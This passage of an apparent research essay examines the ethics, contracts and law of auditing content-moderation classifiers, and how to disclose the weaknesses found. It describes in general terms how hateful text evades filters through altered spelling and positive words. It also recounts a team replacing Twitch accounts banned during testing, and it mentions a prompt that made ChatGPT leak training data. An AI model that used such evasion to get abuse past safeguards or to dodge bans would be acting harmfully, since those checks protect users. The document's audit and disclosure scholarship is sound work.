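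Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several checks, testing them regularly on altered content, and sending uncertain or high-risk cases for further review. A second check helps to the extent that it catches harmful posts the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of harmful posts, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20% do when both miss the same posts. A site that removes whatever either check flags also gets the false positives of both. If each wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts, together they could flag nearly 10%.

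Twitch already used a word list and AutoMod when the team tested it, but both seem to have relied heavily on slurs, so hate without slurs usually got past them. A language model working from written rules would probably be a more useful second check than a longer word list, if the site could tolerate the delay and the extra false positives.

Human reviewers can recognize disguised words and harmless uses of sensitive ones. But if they review only what the classifier flags, they can correct its false positives but not the violations it misses. The work can also be harmful. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and face severe mental health problems.

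A site can find harmful posts its filters missed by acting on user reports and by having people read a random sample of the posts that passed every check. The sample would need to be large where harmful posts are rare, but it would let the site estimate how much evasion gets through.

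## Who can be harmed when researchers probe a live classifier

Outsiders have good reason to test moderation APIs. Websites use them to decide which comments appear, and people whose comments disappear usually can't find out why. Providers publish little that would help them. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not say enough about which model they used, when they updated it or how they had defined hate speech for it. Many known faults, such as Perspective's high scores for German text, came to light only because outside researchers tested the services and published the results.

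Researchers running these tests also use other people's words, attention and computers, usually without asking. If a test is too small or too badly labelled to answer its question, they have used them for nothing, so good design is partly an ethical duty.

### Bystanders and platform staff

A hateful test message on a live site will probably reach someone unless software deletes it outright. Users read it if the filter misses it, and a moderator reads it if the filter holds it for review. The test does more harm when the filter is worse, because many users may read each missed message. Suppose researchers post 200 hateful messages on a busy forum whose filter misses 78% of them, the overall rate in the Twitch audit. Users could see 156 messages, and moderators might have to read the other 44. If 50 people read each missed message, the test exposes users to abuse 7,800 times.

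The Twitch team avoided this by testing only where nobody else could see the messages. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* reports that the team surveyed 43 large platforms and found that only Reddit and Twitch offered both a closed space and moderation tools that researchers could adjust. The team chose Twitch, where streams without tags are private. Messages that AutoMod held went to a queue that the team controlled, so no volunteer moderator had to read them.

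Although the team used closed channels, it acknowledges that the study may have made extra work for Twitch's developers. The team sent about 300,000 messages in all, including repeats under different settings. Twitch kept banning the team's accounts, probably because they looked fraudulent, and the team replaced them using personal and disposable phone numbers and alias email addresses.

Getting around the bans is the hardest part of the study to defend, because bans protect users from abusers who return under new names. But the team kept to Twitch's limits on message rates and told the company about its findings before publication. The test still seems justified, because using closed channels removed the most serious harm. A team that repeats it should first ask Twitch for accounts that are exempt from automatic bans, although Twitch could refuse or treat those accounts differently.

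A person may read some of the texts sent in an API test, even though the test has no audience. When OpenAI built its first classifier, it chose customer texts for human labelling partly because the model's scores for them were high or uncertain. An audit consists largely of such texts. If a provider selects training data this way and includes test traffic, its labellers will read an unusually large share of the audit's hate speech. The texts could also skew the training data towards old research collections. Researchers can reduce both risks by using settings that stop the provider from keeping what they send.

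### The people who wrote the test posts

Many test collections contain real posts, whose authors never agreed to let a researcher send their words to Google or OpenAI years later. Whether this harms them is disputed. *Beyond IRBs* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2016) describes a long argument between minimalists, who count only financial loss as a privacy harm, and maximalists, who consider any collection of data an affront to dignity.

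The risk to people whose writing is used in a moderation audit depends on what they wrote. Someone who writes a rude comment about a football club loses nothing when a classifier scores it. A post in which someone describes being gay in a hostile town is more sensitive, because anyone who searches for the exact wording may find the person who wrote it. Audits of over-moderation need posts like this because classifiers wrongly flag them. Researchers need to take even more care with transcripts of therapy sessions, which Kim and colleagues ran through OpenAI's endpoint.

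Providers may keep what researchers send them, so settings matter. Google states in a 2020 technical description of Perspective that the service may store comments by default for debugging. A researcher who forgets to set the doNotStore flag could leave thousands of people's posts on Google's computers. OpenAI's *Your data* describes two arrangements, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, that keep customers' content out of the logs OpenAI uses to look for abuse, with rare exceptions for images and files. The rules vary by endpoint, so researchers should check which ones apply to moderation before sending anything sensitive.

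Removing usernames, email addresses and phone numbers before sending the texts also takes little effort and rarely changes what a post means. Sentences written for testing, such as those in HateCheck, avoid the problem almost entirely, but they are less like real posts.

Publishing the results creates another risk. The archive of Perspective scores from Hartmann and colleagues contains identifiers and scores but no texts, so it does not restore posts that their authors have deleted. But an identifier can still lead readers to a post that is online, and the archive pairs that post with a score that labels it toxic, perhaps wrongly. Withholding the texts also does not affect the copies that the researchers sent to Google for scoring.

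### Researchers and annotators

Software sends the test messages, so nobody has to read all of them, but people still have to read texts to label them and work out why a classifier failed. In the 2025 audit, the two team members who coded the errors each read about 1,300 texts, many of them hateful.

Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, warn that repeated exposure to hateful text can cause vicarious trauma, lasting distress from contact with abuse aimed at others. They compare such text to the hazardous materials in a chemistry laboratory, where safety rules are routine. They advise explaining the risks before work begins, checking on everyone regularly, limiting how much each person reads, providing psychological support and discussing the experience afterwards. People should also have an anonymous way to report problems.

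Limiting exposure is probably the easiest part to apply to an audit. Programmers can build and debug their software with harmless dummy text and use the real collection only for the final run. Reading only a random sample of the errors, as the 2025 audit team did, also helps. Masking slurs is less useful, because an annotator often can't judge a post without knowing which word it contains.

Kirk and colleagues argue that the experience of groups targeted by hate speech should guide decisions about what is harmful, but annotators from these groups may also find the work most upsetting. A team could ask them only about texts where their knowledge matters, such as those with reclaimed slurs, and let others label open threats. It should pay them properly and let them skip texts without losing money. Using a language model as the annotator spares people the reading but introduces labelling errors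 like those that Becker and colleagues found.

Crowd workers are especially easy to neglect because they may work alone, for a few hours, with no access to a university's counselling service. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating annotators as members of the research team, but acknowledge that, as well-resourced researchers at Western institutions, they may have missed some needs of low-paid annotators.

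Researchers can face more personal abuse when they publish. After one paper on online misogyny, harassers published its authors' private information, complained to their funders and filed freedom of information requests to waste their time. Politicians publicly attacked the authors and their institution. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to warn their employer before publishing and to remove personal contact details from the web. They also propose HarmCheck, a short checklist on which researchers record how they protected annotators, readers and the people in the data.

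### The provider

The audit's five million queries, spread over five services, were few compared with the services' normal traffic. Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, so the whole audit equalled 1% of one day's requests to that service. At Perspective's limit of one query a second, two weeks of continuous requests comes to about 1.2 million queries, or fewer than two in every 10,000 that the service would have handled in that time at its 2021 rate.

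Paid services recover some of the cost of an audit from the researchers. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls at the time of the audit, so a million calls would have cost the researchers $400. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint were free, so the companies bore the cost. The expense is trivial for firms of that size, but the same test could strain a small company's free service.

Researchers should still avoid queries they don't need. If a service misses 20% of hateful texts, a random sample of 1,000 such texts measures that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A sample of 25,000 narrows the margin to about 0.5 points, but the extra precision rarely changes a conclusion. Comparing eight groups or testing single words takes far more queries. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research into methods that choose the most informative queries, mainly to make audits affordable.

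A provider might also complain that nobody told it about the test. Every customer sends text to the API and records the score, so researchers who do the same deceive nobody by not stating their purpose, unless the provider has asked. Jigsaw did ask researchers to apply for access to Perspective, and a false answer on that form would have been deceptive. Researchers have a good reason not to announce the exact timing and texts of a test. A provider that knew them could give those requests special treatment, and the results would then not describe the service that ordinary customers get.

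The Twitch test was more deceptive, because the team posed as an ordinary streamer and viewers and replaced accounts that Twitch had banned. Telling Twitch afterwards partly made up for the deception, much as debriefing participants does after a psychology experiment.

The fact that a provider might lose customers is no reason to withhold an accurate finding, but inaccurate criticism does real harm. If the choice of categories inflated Google's error rates in the 2025 audit, for example, readers may blame the company for a fault in the test. Checking surprising results with the provider before publication reduces that risk.

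### Material that researchers must never send

Some content is off limits, however useful the test would be. OpenAI tells customers never to submit known child sexual abuse material, and not to send suspected material to omni-moderation. It has a separate image classifier for approved organizations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the law requires the company to report apparent cases. It therefore keeps flagged images for manual review, even for customers whose data it does not otherwise retain.

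Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so ordinary researchers could not build a test set even if providers allowed it. Many countries also ban AI-generated versions. Outsiders therefore can't measure how much of this material a service misses and have to rely on providers and specially authorized organizations. Researchers can still measure some over-moderation, for example by checking whether omni-moderation's text category for sexual content involving minors wrongly flags court reports or child-protection advice.

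A team that collects apparently legal pornography from the web can't be sure that everyone in the images is an adult or agreed to publication, so it should use a source that has checked age and consent. Kirk and colleagues add that terrorist material probably requires safeguards beyond those in their guidelines.

### Two designs under the Menlo Report

The best-known ethical guide for this kind of work comes from computer security. Kenneally and Dittrich (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, take three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American guide to research on people, and add a fourth:

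- Respect for persons: let people decide whether to take part, and consider those whom the research affects without studying them.
- Beneficence: weigh probable harms against benefits to society, and reduce the harms.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: follow laws and contracts, be open about methods and accept responsibility for the results.

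The table applies them to two designs. In the API test, researchers send a public dataset to a moderation API. In the community test, which is hypothetical, they post hateful messages in an active forum to see which ones disappear.

| Principle | API test | Community test |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Authors have not agreed, but nobody contacts or observes them | Members take part without knowing it and cannot refuse |
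| Beneficence | Small privacy risk, which settings can reduce | Members and moderators read real abuse |
| Justice | Annotators from targeted groups may carry much of the burden | The groups that the messages attack suffer most |
| Respect for law and public interest | The provider's terms apply, and the team can publish its methods | The posts probably break the forum's rules, and the team must hide its purpose |

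Consent is the clearest difference. Under the American rules that Kenneally and Dittrich describe, an ethics board can waive consent if the research carries no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards. The API test can usually meet these conditions, since tracing the people who wrote 50,000 old comments would be impracticable and might invade their privacy more than the test does.

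The risk alone would probably rule out the community test. A person who reads a threat against their religion can't tell that a researcher wrote it, and may stop using the forum before any explanation arrives. The explanation can also cause harm. Kenneally and Dittrich note that researchers who send people fake scam emails may ask to skip it because learning of the deception could harm people more than a real scam would. The forum owner's permission would help with the rules, but it would not mean that every member had agreed.

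A defender could reply that members of a large forum already see abuse every day, so 200 more messages would add little, while the findings might protect thousands of people. Kenneally and Dittrich do tell boards to judge risks against what people experience in normal use. This argument has some force for mild insults on a site full of them. It is much weaker for threats and slurs, because existing abuse does not entitle a researcher to add more, and the people harmed may gain nothing from the findings.

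The community test also has to provide information that safer methods can't. Researchers can use a closed channel to test what the software blocks, and a random sample of existing posts to estimate how much hate gets through. Neither method shows how quickly members report abuse or how moderators respond, but researchers could learn this from a site's own records without posting new abuse. Posting harmless messages to check for over-moderation is easier to justify, since it mainly takes a little of the moderators' time and adds some clutter to the forum.

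### Why ethics boards may not look at API tests

Many boards would consider the API test outside their remit. The American rules quoted in the Menlo Report define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A team that downloads a public dataset and sends it to a company's computer interacts with nobody, and the posts are arguably not private. Hartmann and colleagues reason similarly in their 2026 paper, stating that their study "does not involve human subjects". They labelled only published papers and recruited no participants.

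Kenneally and Dittrich want reviewers to ask whether research could harm people, rather than whether it has human subjects in the technical sense. By that standard, an API test deserves at least a brief review, because it can affect authors, annotators and the provider's staff. Some institutions exempt existing public data from review, but the exemption may not cover data that identifies people, even if anyone can download it. Kenneally and Dittrich also warn that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt risky studies.

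Full board review of every API test could delay useful audits by months to protect people from a very small risk, and a board that knows little about classifiers might miss the real problems, such as a retention setting. A short written assessment is more proportionate for most API tests. It would list the people the test could affect, the data the provider will keep, and someone who can stop the test. Researchers without a board, including many independent ones, could write the same assessment and publish it with their results. A test that shows hateful messages to people who have not agreed to see them should always go to a full board.

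## Contracts and laws that govern outside testing

Anyone who opens an account with a moderation API accepts the provider's terms, so a test can break a contract even if it harms nobody. For most audits, those terms matter more than criminal law. Researchers can usually send labelled texts through an ordinary account and count the mistakes without breaking the rules. The legal risk rises when they evade a limit, copy the model or return after a ban.

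### What three providers' terms say

The table compares terms from OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google's general API terms | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" | Banned, along with attempts to "extract the source code" | Banned, along with attempts to "derive the source code" |
| Rate limits | Customers may not "circumvent any rate limits" | Customers may not "attempt to circumvent" limits but can ask for higher ones | Customers may not try to avoid "exceeding usage limits or quotas" |
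| Safeguards | Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Customers may not "interfere with or disrupt" the APIs | Customers may use services only as the agreement expressly permits |
| Publishing test results | Research publications are welcome | No clause | Allowed if others can repeat the test |

The restrictions in the first column come from OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026. OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, has the same restrictions, so they probably haven't changed for other customers. Google's general terms date from November 2021, and any terms specific to an API override them. The restrictions in the last column come from AWS's customer agreement, updated in June 2026.

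An error-rate test measures how often a service is wrong and doesn't try to recover its code, so it is not reverse engineering in the usual sense. OpenAI's definition is broader than the other two and covers any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its systems. The Shapley analysis by Hartmann and colleagues, which estimated how much each word moved a score, is closer to reverse engineering, but it still describes the model's behaviour from outside.

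Training a new classifier to imitate a service's scores is much riskier. OpenAI bans model extraction and the use of its output to develop competing models. It makes an exception for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. A researcher who trained a toxicity classifier on the endpoint's scores and put it online for free would lose that exception, and might have to argue that a free research tool doesn't compete with OpenAI.

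It is less clear whether OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards covers tests of evasion. The ban plainly covers someone who tricks ChatGPT into giving dangerous instructions. A researcher who alters an image to see whether the moderation endpoint misses it could reasonably argue that the endpoint is the product under test and that there is nothing behind it to break into. But the agreement makes no exception for research. Neither do OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, which require customers to use its APIs only as the documentation describes. For a large evasion test, getting written permission is safer than relying on a favourable reading of the terms.

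### Permission to publish

In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on the weaknesses of its models, including "safety or bias problems". It also reserves the right to take "appropriate actions" to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. The policy mentions GPT-3, a model from 2020, but OpenAI still lists the policy under *Terms & policies*.

OpenAI's services agreement bars either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. The clause seems aimed at marketing and is a poor fit for a paper that names the model it tested. OpenAI would also find it awkward to enforce the clause against research it publicly invites. But the agreement takes priority over the publication policy wherever the two conflict, so the policy protects researchers less than it seems to.

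AWS gives the clearest permission. Its service terms, updated in May 2026, let customers run and publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat the test and also give that information to AWS. In return, AWS may test the customer's own products and publish the results, which has little effect on a university unless it sells software. The permission doesn't cover preview services, whose test results AWS owns and treats as confidential.

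Auditors should give others what they need to repeat a test, whether or not a contract requires it. If they all published their exact category settings, outsiders could check whether a surprising error rate came from the service or the test.

Some software contracts contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmarks without consent. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose 1980s benchmark made Oracle's database look slow. A post on Google's developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes an undated Google Cloud term that required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing benchmark results. Google Cloud's contract is separate from the general API terms in the table, so anyone testing its moderateText service should read the current benchmarking clause first.

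Google's general terms forbid customers to "build databases" from content that an API returns, or to keep permanent copies of it, unless the content's owner or the law permits it. The clause seems to have been written for things like maps and videos, and it's unclear from the terms whether a toxicity score counts as content. If it does, researchers could be in breach for keeping a spreadsheet of the scores, which others need to check the study.

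### Rights over the test texts

Contracts also cover the data researchers send. OpenAI's customers promise that they have all the rights and permissions they need for their input. AWS's customers promise that they have given any privacy notices and obtained any consents that the law requires for personal data. A team that uses old posts without their authors' consent therefore depends on the dataset's licence and on exceptions in privacy and copyright law, even if anyone can download the dataset.

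OpenAI's agreement bars the company from using customers' content to improve its services without their consent. But Google's general terms give it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use submitted content to provide, secure and improve its APIs, within its privacy policies. Researchers therefore have a contractual as well as an ethical reason to compare providers before submitting sensitive posts.

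### What a breach can bring

The most likely penalty is losing access. Google can suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the terms, and can end access at any time for any reason. AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice of a material breach. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn customers first. Losing access halfway through can ruin a study, and if the team uses a shared university account, colleagues on unrelated projects may lose access too.

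OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in credits but states that safety researchers are "still bound" by the usual policies. Researchers who think OpenAI warned or suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre.

A provider could also seek damages. OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration after an attempt to settle them informally, although OpenAI can still ask a court to stop misuse. The agreement normally excludes claims for lost profits, unless the customer has broken the restrictions in the table. A separate clause caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which may be nothing for a team that uses only the free moderation endpoint.

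That cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, so a team that knowingly breaks a rule may lose its protection. It also doesn't apply when the customer has to cover a claim that someone else brings against OpenAI, such as one from a person whose post the team submitted.

Twitch's bans are a clear case of a company acting against the accounts of people auditing its moderation, but they are little evidence of how API providers treat researchers. Public records also don't reliably show how often API auditors get into trouble, because arbitration is private and a team that loses access early may never publish.

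Platforms have disabled researchers' accounts and taken researchers to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with volunteers' help. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech there, and accused it of breaking X's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Neither case involved a moderation API, but the second shows that a company can make critical research expensive even when a judge dismisses its lawsuit.

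### When breaking the terms is a crime in the United States

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA. It criminalizes obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Companies can also sue under it, usually after showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The statute has no exception for research. For bias tests and security tests alike, liability depends on whether the researcher had permission to access the computer.

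For years prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms could amount to exceeding authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

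This reasoning protects most API audits, whatever their purpose. A researcher with a valid key who sends texts to the documented address has gone through an open gate, even if the provider dislikes the study. However, the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A term that forbids access altogether is therefore riskier to ignore than one that limits what a customer may do with the results.

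In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that they could not be prosecuted for creating fake profiles on hiring websites whose terms banned false information. They wanted to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. The judge concluded that breaking such terms would not by itself violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. The decision is the closest American precedent for a bias audit, but it comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

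The Justice Department changed its policy in May 2022 to tell federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. A stolen password or an exposed database clearly fits that definition. A classifier that flags the word "gay" too often is unfair, but people wouldn't normally call that a security flaw, so the policy probably doesn't protect bias testing.

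Another part of the same policy helps bias researchers more. It directs prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a state from prosecuting under its own law or a company from suing. A later administration could also withdraw the policy.

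In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough for a CFAA claim, but that a company had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after a letter ordered it to stop. *Van Buren* leaves some doubt about how far that ruling still reaches, but a team that opens new accounts after being personally notified of a ban still takes a much greater risk than one that only breaks a term, however good its reasons.

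Researchers whose tests are legal under the CFAA, the US anti-hacking law, can still face a claim for breaking the provider's terms. In 2022, the data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

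### The Copyright Office's decision on AI research

A separate American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups asked for another that would let people bypass protections on generative AI systems to study bias and other aspects of trustworthiness.

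The Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but found too little evidence that section 1201 was preventing it. Researchers described obstacles, such as suspended accounts and limits on use, that came largely from the companies' control over their platforms and that an exemption would not remove. Exemptions last three years, so the next set is due in October 2027.

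The reasoning was sound on the narrow legal question, and it also shows why the exemption would have done little for moderation audits. Researchers who test the OpenAI endpoint or Amazon's service don't bypass any access controls, because they use a key the provider issued. If they get into trouble, it will almost always be under the provider's terms, which the Copyright Office can't change.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

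European law, by contrast, requires some companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, or what the company does to reduce them.

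If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, arguing that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The European Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025, which took effect on 29 October. They set up a common portal for applications and require platforms to publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. The rules include data about automated moderation systems among their examples.

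The Commission has enforced a separate provision of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can already see on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that stopped eligible researchers from collecting it themselves. A very large platform in Europe therefore can't rely on its terms to block research that Article 40 protects.

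None of this applies to a separate moderation service. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. Perspective does neither for its customers, since it only returns scores. Google's ownership of Perspective doesn't change this, because the duty applies to particular services, such as YouTube, not to everything a company runs. The same argument covers OpenAI's endpoint and Amazon's toxicity detection.

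When a very large platform uses an outside classifier, it still has duties for its own moderation, so researchers could get round this by requesting the scores it received, the thresholds it set and the decisions that followed. These records would be better evidence of what happened to real posts than an API test. But many of Perspective's best-known customers are news sites, and the Act's introduction gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that need not make the newspaper a platform. Article 40 does not cover those sites or the classifier they use.

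Extending the law to large moderation services would make sense in principle, because one faulty classifier can affect hundreds of websites. The number of texts a service scores would be a better test of which services to include than its number of monthly users, since most people whose comments Perspective scored never visited Perspective. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't authorize them to post test messages or open fake accounts, so even if it were extended, they would still need permission to probe a live system.

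### The case for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises, called safe harbours, to researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted practices for disclosing what they found, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Several hundred people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

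The second part is needed because a company could keep its promise not to sue while its abuse filters shut down every serious test. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Another option was an impartial appeal for people whose accounts the company had suspended. They saw existing researcher programmes as a poor substitute, because a company that decides who gets access can favour people it expects to be friendly.

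The main objection to a safe harbour is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Someone caught extracting dangerous instructions from a chatbot could say they were testing its safeguards, and the company would have to work out whether this was true. Clear conditions reduce this problem, since anyone who spread the harmful material or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection. But a company often has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the person will do with the results.

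This objection is much weaker for moderation APIs, because they return scores and can't write a threat or explain how to make a weapon. The remaining danger is that someone uses the scores to find hateful wording that gets through. Anyone with an ordinary account can already do that, so promising not to punish researchers would add little risk.

The second objection is cost. Staff would have to check applications, answer appeals and keep the abuse filters from catching approved tests. A small provider might prefer to offer researchers no API. Most of the cost comes from the technical part, however. A promise not to sue over an accurate, published error rate needs almost no staff, so even a small provider could make it now.

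### Which companies have made the promise

Safe harbours for security research are well established. On Bugcrowd, a website where companies reward people who report flaws, OpenAI promises "Safe Harbor protection" for vulnerability research. It bases its policy on disclose.io, a set of standard terms that other companies can also use.

Whether such a promise covers a test for bias depends on what counts as a vulnerability. One OpenAI policy, on cataloguing security flaws, excludes a model's "behavior or content" and directs people to other channels for those problems. OpenAI (2026) opened one such channel in March, a bounty programme for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security flaws. Accepting a report doesn't amount to promising not to sue or suspend the person who sends it, so researchers should check the programme's rules for that promise.

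HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd, went further in January 2026 with a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. This is closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, because it covers AI behaviour as well as break-ins. It protects researchers only when they test systems that an adopting company has included. A provider of a moderation API could remove most of the doubt about coverage by naming the API and stating that tests of accuracy and bias are in scope.

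### A university tests a paid API

Suppose a university team wants to measure Amazon's toxicity detection on a public dataset of 20,000 posts, each 200 characters long. At the price and rate limit that Hartmann and colleagues recorded ($0.0001 per 100 characters and 20 queries a second), the test would cost about $4, before any minimum charge, and take about 17 minutes. The team then publishes the false positive and false negative rates.

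The contract allows this because the team uses its own account, stays within the limits and doesn't try to recover Amazon's code. AWS's benchmark clause permits publication if the team discloses what others need to repeat the test, which in practice means the dataset's version, the code, the categories, the threshold and the date. The team must also send these to AWS. If the dataset's licence forbids sharing the posts, a reference to the original source should be enough, though the clause doesn't specify this.

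American computer-crime law is not a serious concern. AWS gave the team access, so its access is authorized under *Van Buren*, whether it is looking for bias or a security flaw. The Justice Department's protection for security research probably doesn't apply, but the team doesn't need it. The team doesn't need a copyright exemption either, because it bypasses no technical lock. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is irrelevant because the service is not a platform. A safe harbour would be reassuring but isn't necessary.

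AWS could still be unhappy with the results, but its agreement bars either side from claiming for lost profits, customers or goodwill, and caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous year. If the team had bought nothing else from that service, the cap would be about $4.

The dataset is a bigger financial risk than the findings. The cap doesn't apply to outsiders' claims that the team has to cover, such as one from a person whose private information was in a post. A European university also needs a legal basis under the EU's data protection law to send posts that identify people, and stricter rules apply if the posts reveal someone's religion or sexual orientation. The team can lower this risk by removing names and contact details before the test and by choosing a dataset whose licence clearly allows the use.

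Small changes to the design would change the answer. Opening ten accounts to finish about 15 minutes sooner would break the ban on avoiding usage limits. If the team tested a preview feature, it could not publish the results. If AWS suspended the account and told the team to stop, continuing under a colleague's name could turn a contract dispute into a hacking claim. The team should appeal instead and, if that fails, publish the results it already has.

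## Reporting weaknesses to providers and to the public

A team that is free to publish an audit still has to decide whether to tell the provider first, how long to wait and how much of the test to release. Software security has an established procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a weakness privately and publishes after an agreed time. This works reasonably well for methods of evasion, but when the weakness is bias, a long wait mostly hurts the people whose comments the service wrongly flags.

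### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher finds that customers of an online shop can read each other's messages. The researcher sends the shop a private report with enough detail to reproduce the fault. The shop acknowledges the report, confirms the fault and repairs it. Both sides then publish. If several companies have the same fault, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them release their repairs together.

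Delaying publication keeps the fault from attackers while nobody can defend against it, and a deadline stops the company from putting off the repair. Ninety days is a common limit. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days.

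*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that disclosure made software companies release fixes much sooner. Reporting privately also helps the researcher, because it is evidence of good faith if the company threatens legal action.

### Why bias is a poor fit

The official definition of a software vulnerability covers weaknesses that damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues point out that many reports of bias don't meet this definition. For example, a moderation API that flags "I am a gay man" hasn't leaked any data or gone offline.

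A single wrong score isn't much of a finding either, because people expect a classifier to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare it to one email that a spam filter misses. The provider can add the email to its training data but learns little from the report. A bias report therefore has to show a pattern, such as a higher false positive rate for one group across hundreds of matched sentences.

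Bias also can't be fixed with a single change. Jigsaw's extra training examples removed less than a third of the disparity between identity terms. A provider may have to collect new data, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse for another group, so most of the problem could remain after ninety days.

Meanwhile, people are losing comments, and the provider's customers could reduce the harm if they knew about the problem. A news site could send comments containing the affected terms to a moderator, or raise its removal threshold for them. Many customers could make such changes on the day they read the audit, whereas users of faulty software often have to wait for the company to fix it.

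Attackers gain little from learning that a service flags harmless mentions of gay people. They could gain more from a study of under-moderation, which may reveal the groups a service protects least. Explaining the mistakes can even show attackers how to evade the service. The 2025 audit of five services found that positive words often lowered the scores of hateful texts, which is useful both to the provider and to someone who wants to get abuse through.

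Two to four weeks' notice seems enough for most bias findings. That gives the provider time to point out a mistake in the audit, though not to retrain a model. Google could probably have said within days whether its topic categories had inflated its error rates in the five-service audit.

### When a delay protects people

A new evasion method is different because anyone can use it the day it is published. If the provider can block it within a few weeks, delaying publication until then spares people abuse.

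The case for waiting to publish is weaker if the method is old or easy to guess. Researchers showed in 2017 that altered spelling could get toxic phrases past Perspective, so keeping the general idea secret now would protect nobody. But it is worth holding back a specific alteration that nobody has described and that gets most threats past a particular service.

Some weaknesses are hard to fix without making the service less useful. Cattell and colleagues describe a flaw in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that let outsiders use the filter's scores to build a copy of its model. The fix involved giving out less information, which a moderation API can't easily do because its customers need the scores to set their thresholds.

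If OpenAI fixed a weakness in a new dated version of omni-moderation, customers who had requested the old version by name would remain exposed until they switched. Researchers should therefore check which versions are still available before they publish details. They should also save the service's original responses, with dates, before reporting a weakness, because outsiders may be unable to reproduce it once the provider has changed the model.

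### Who decides whether a report is right

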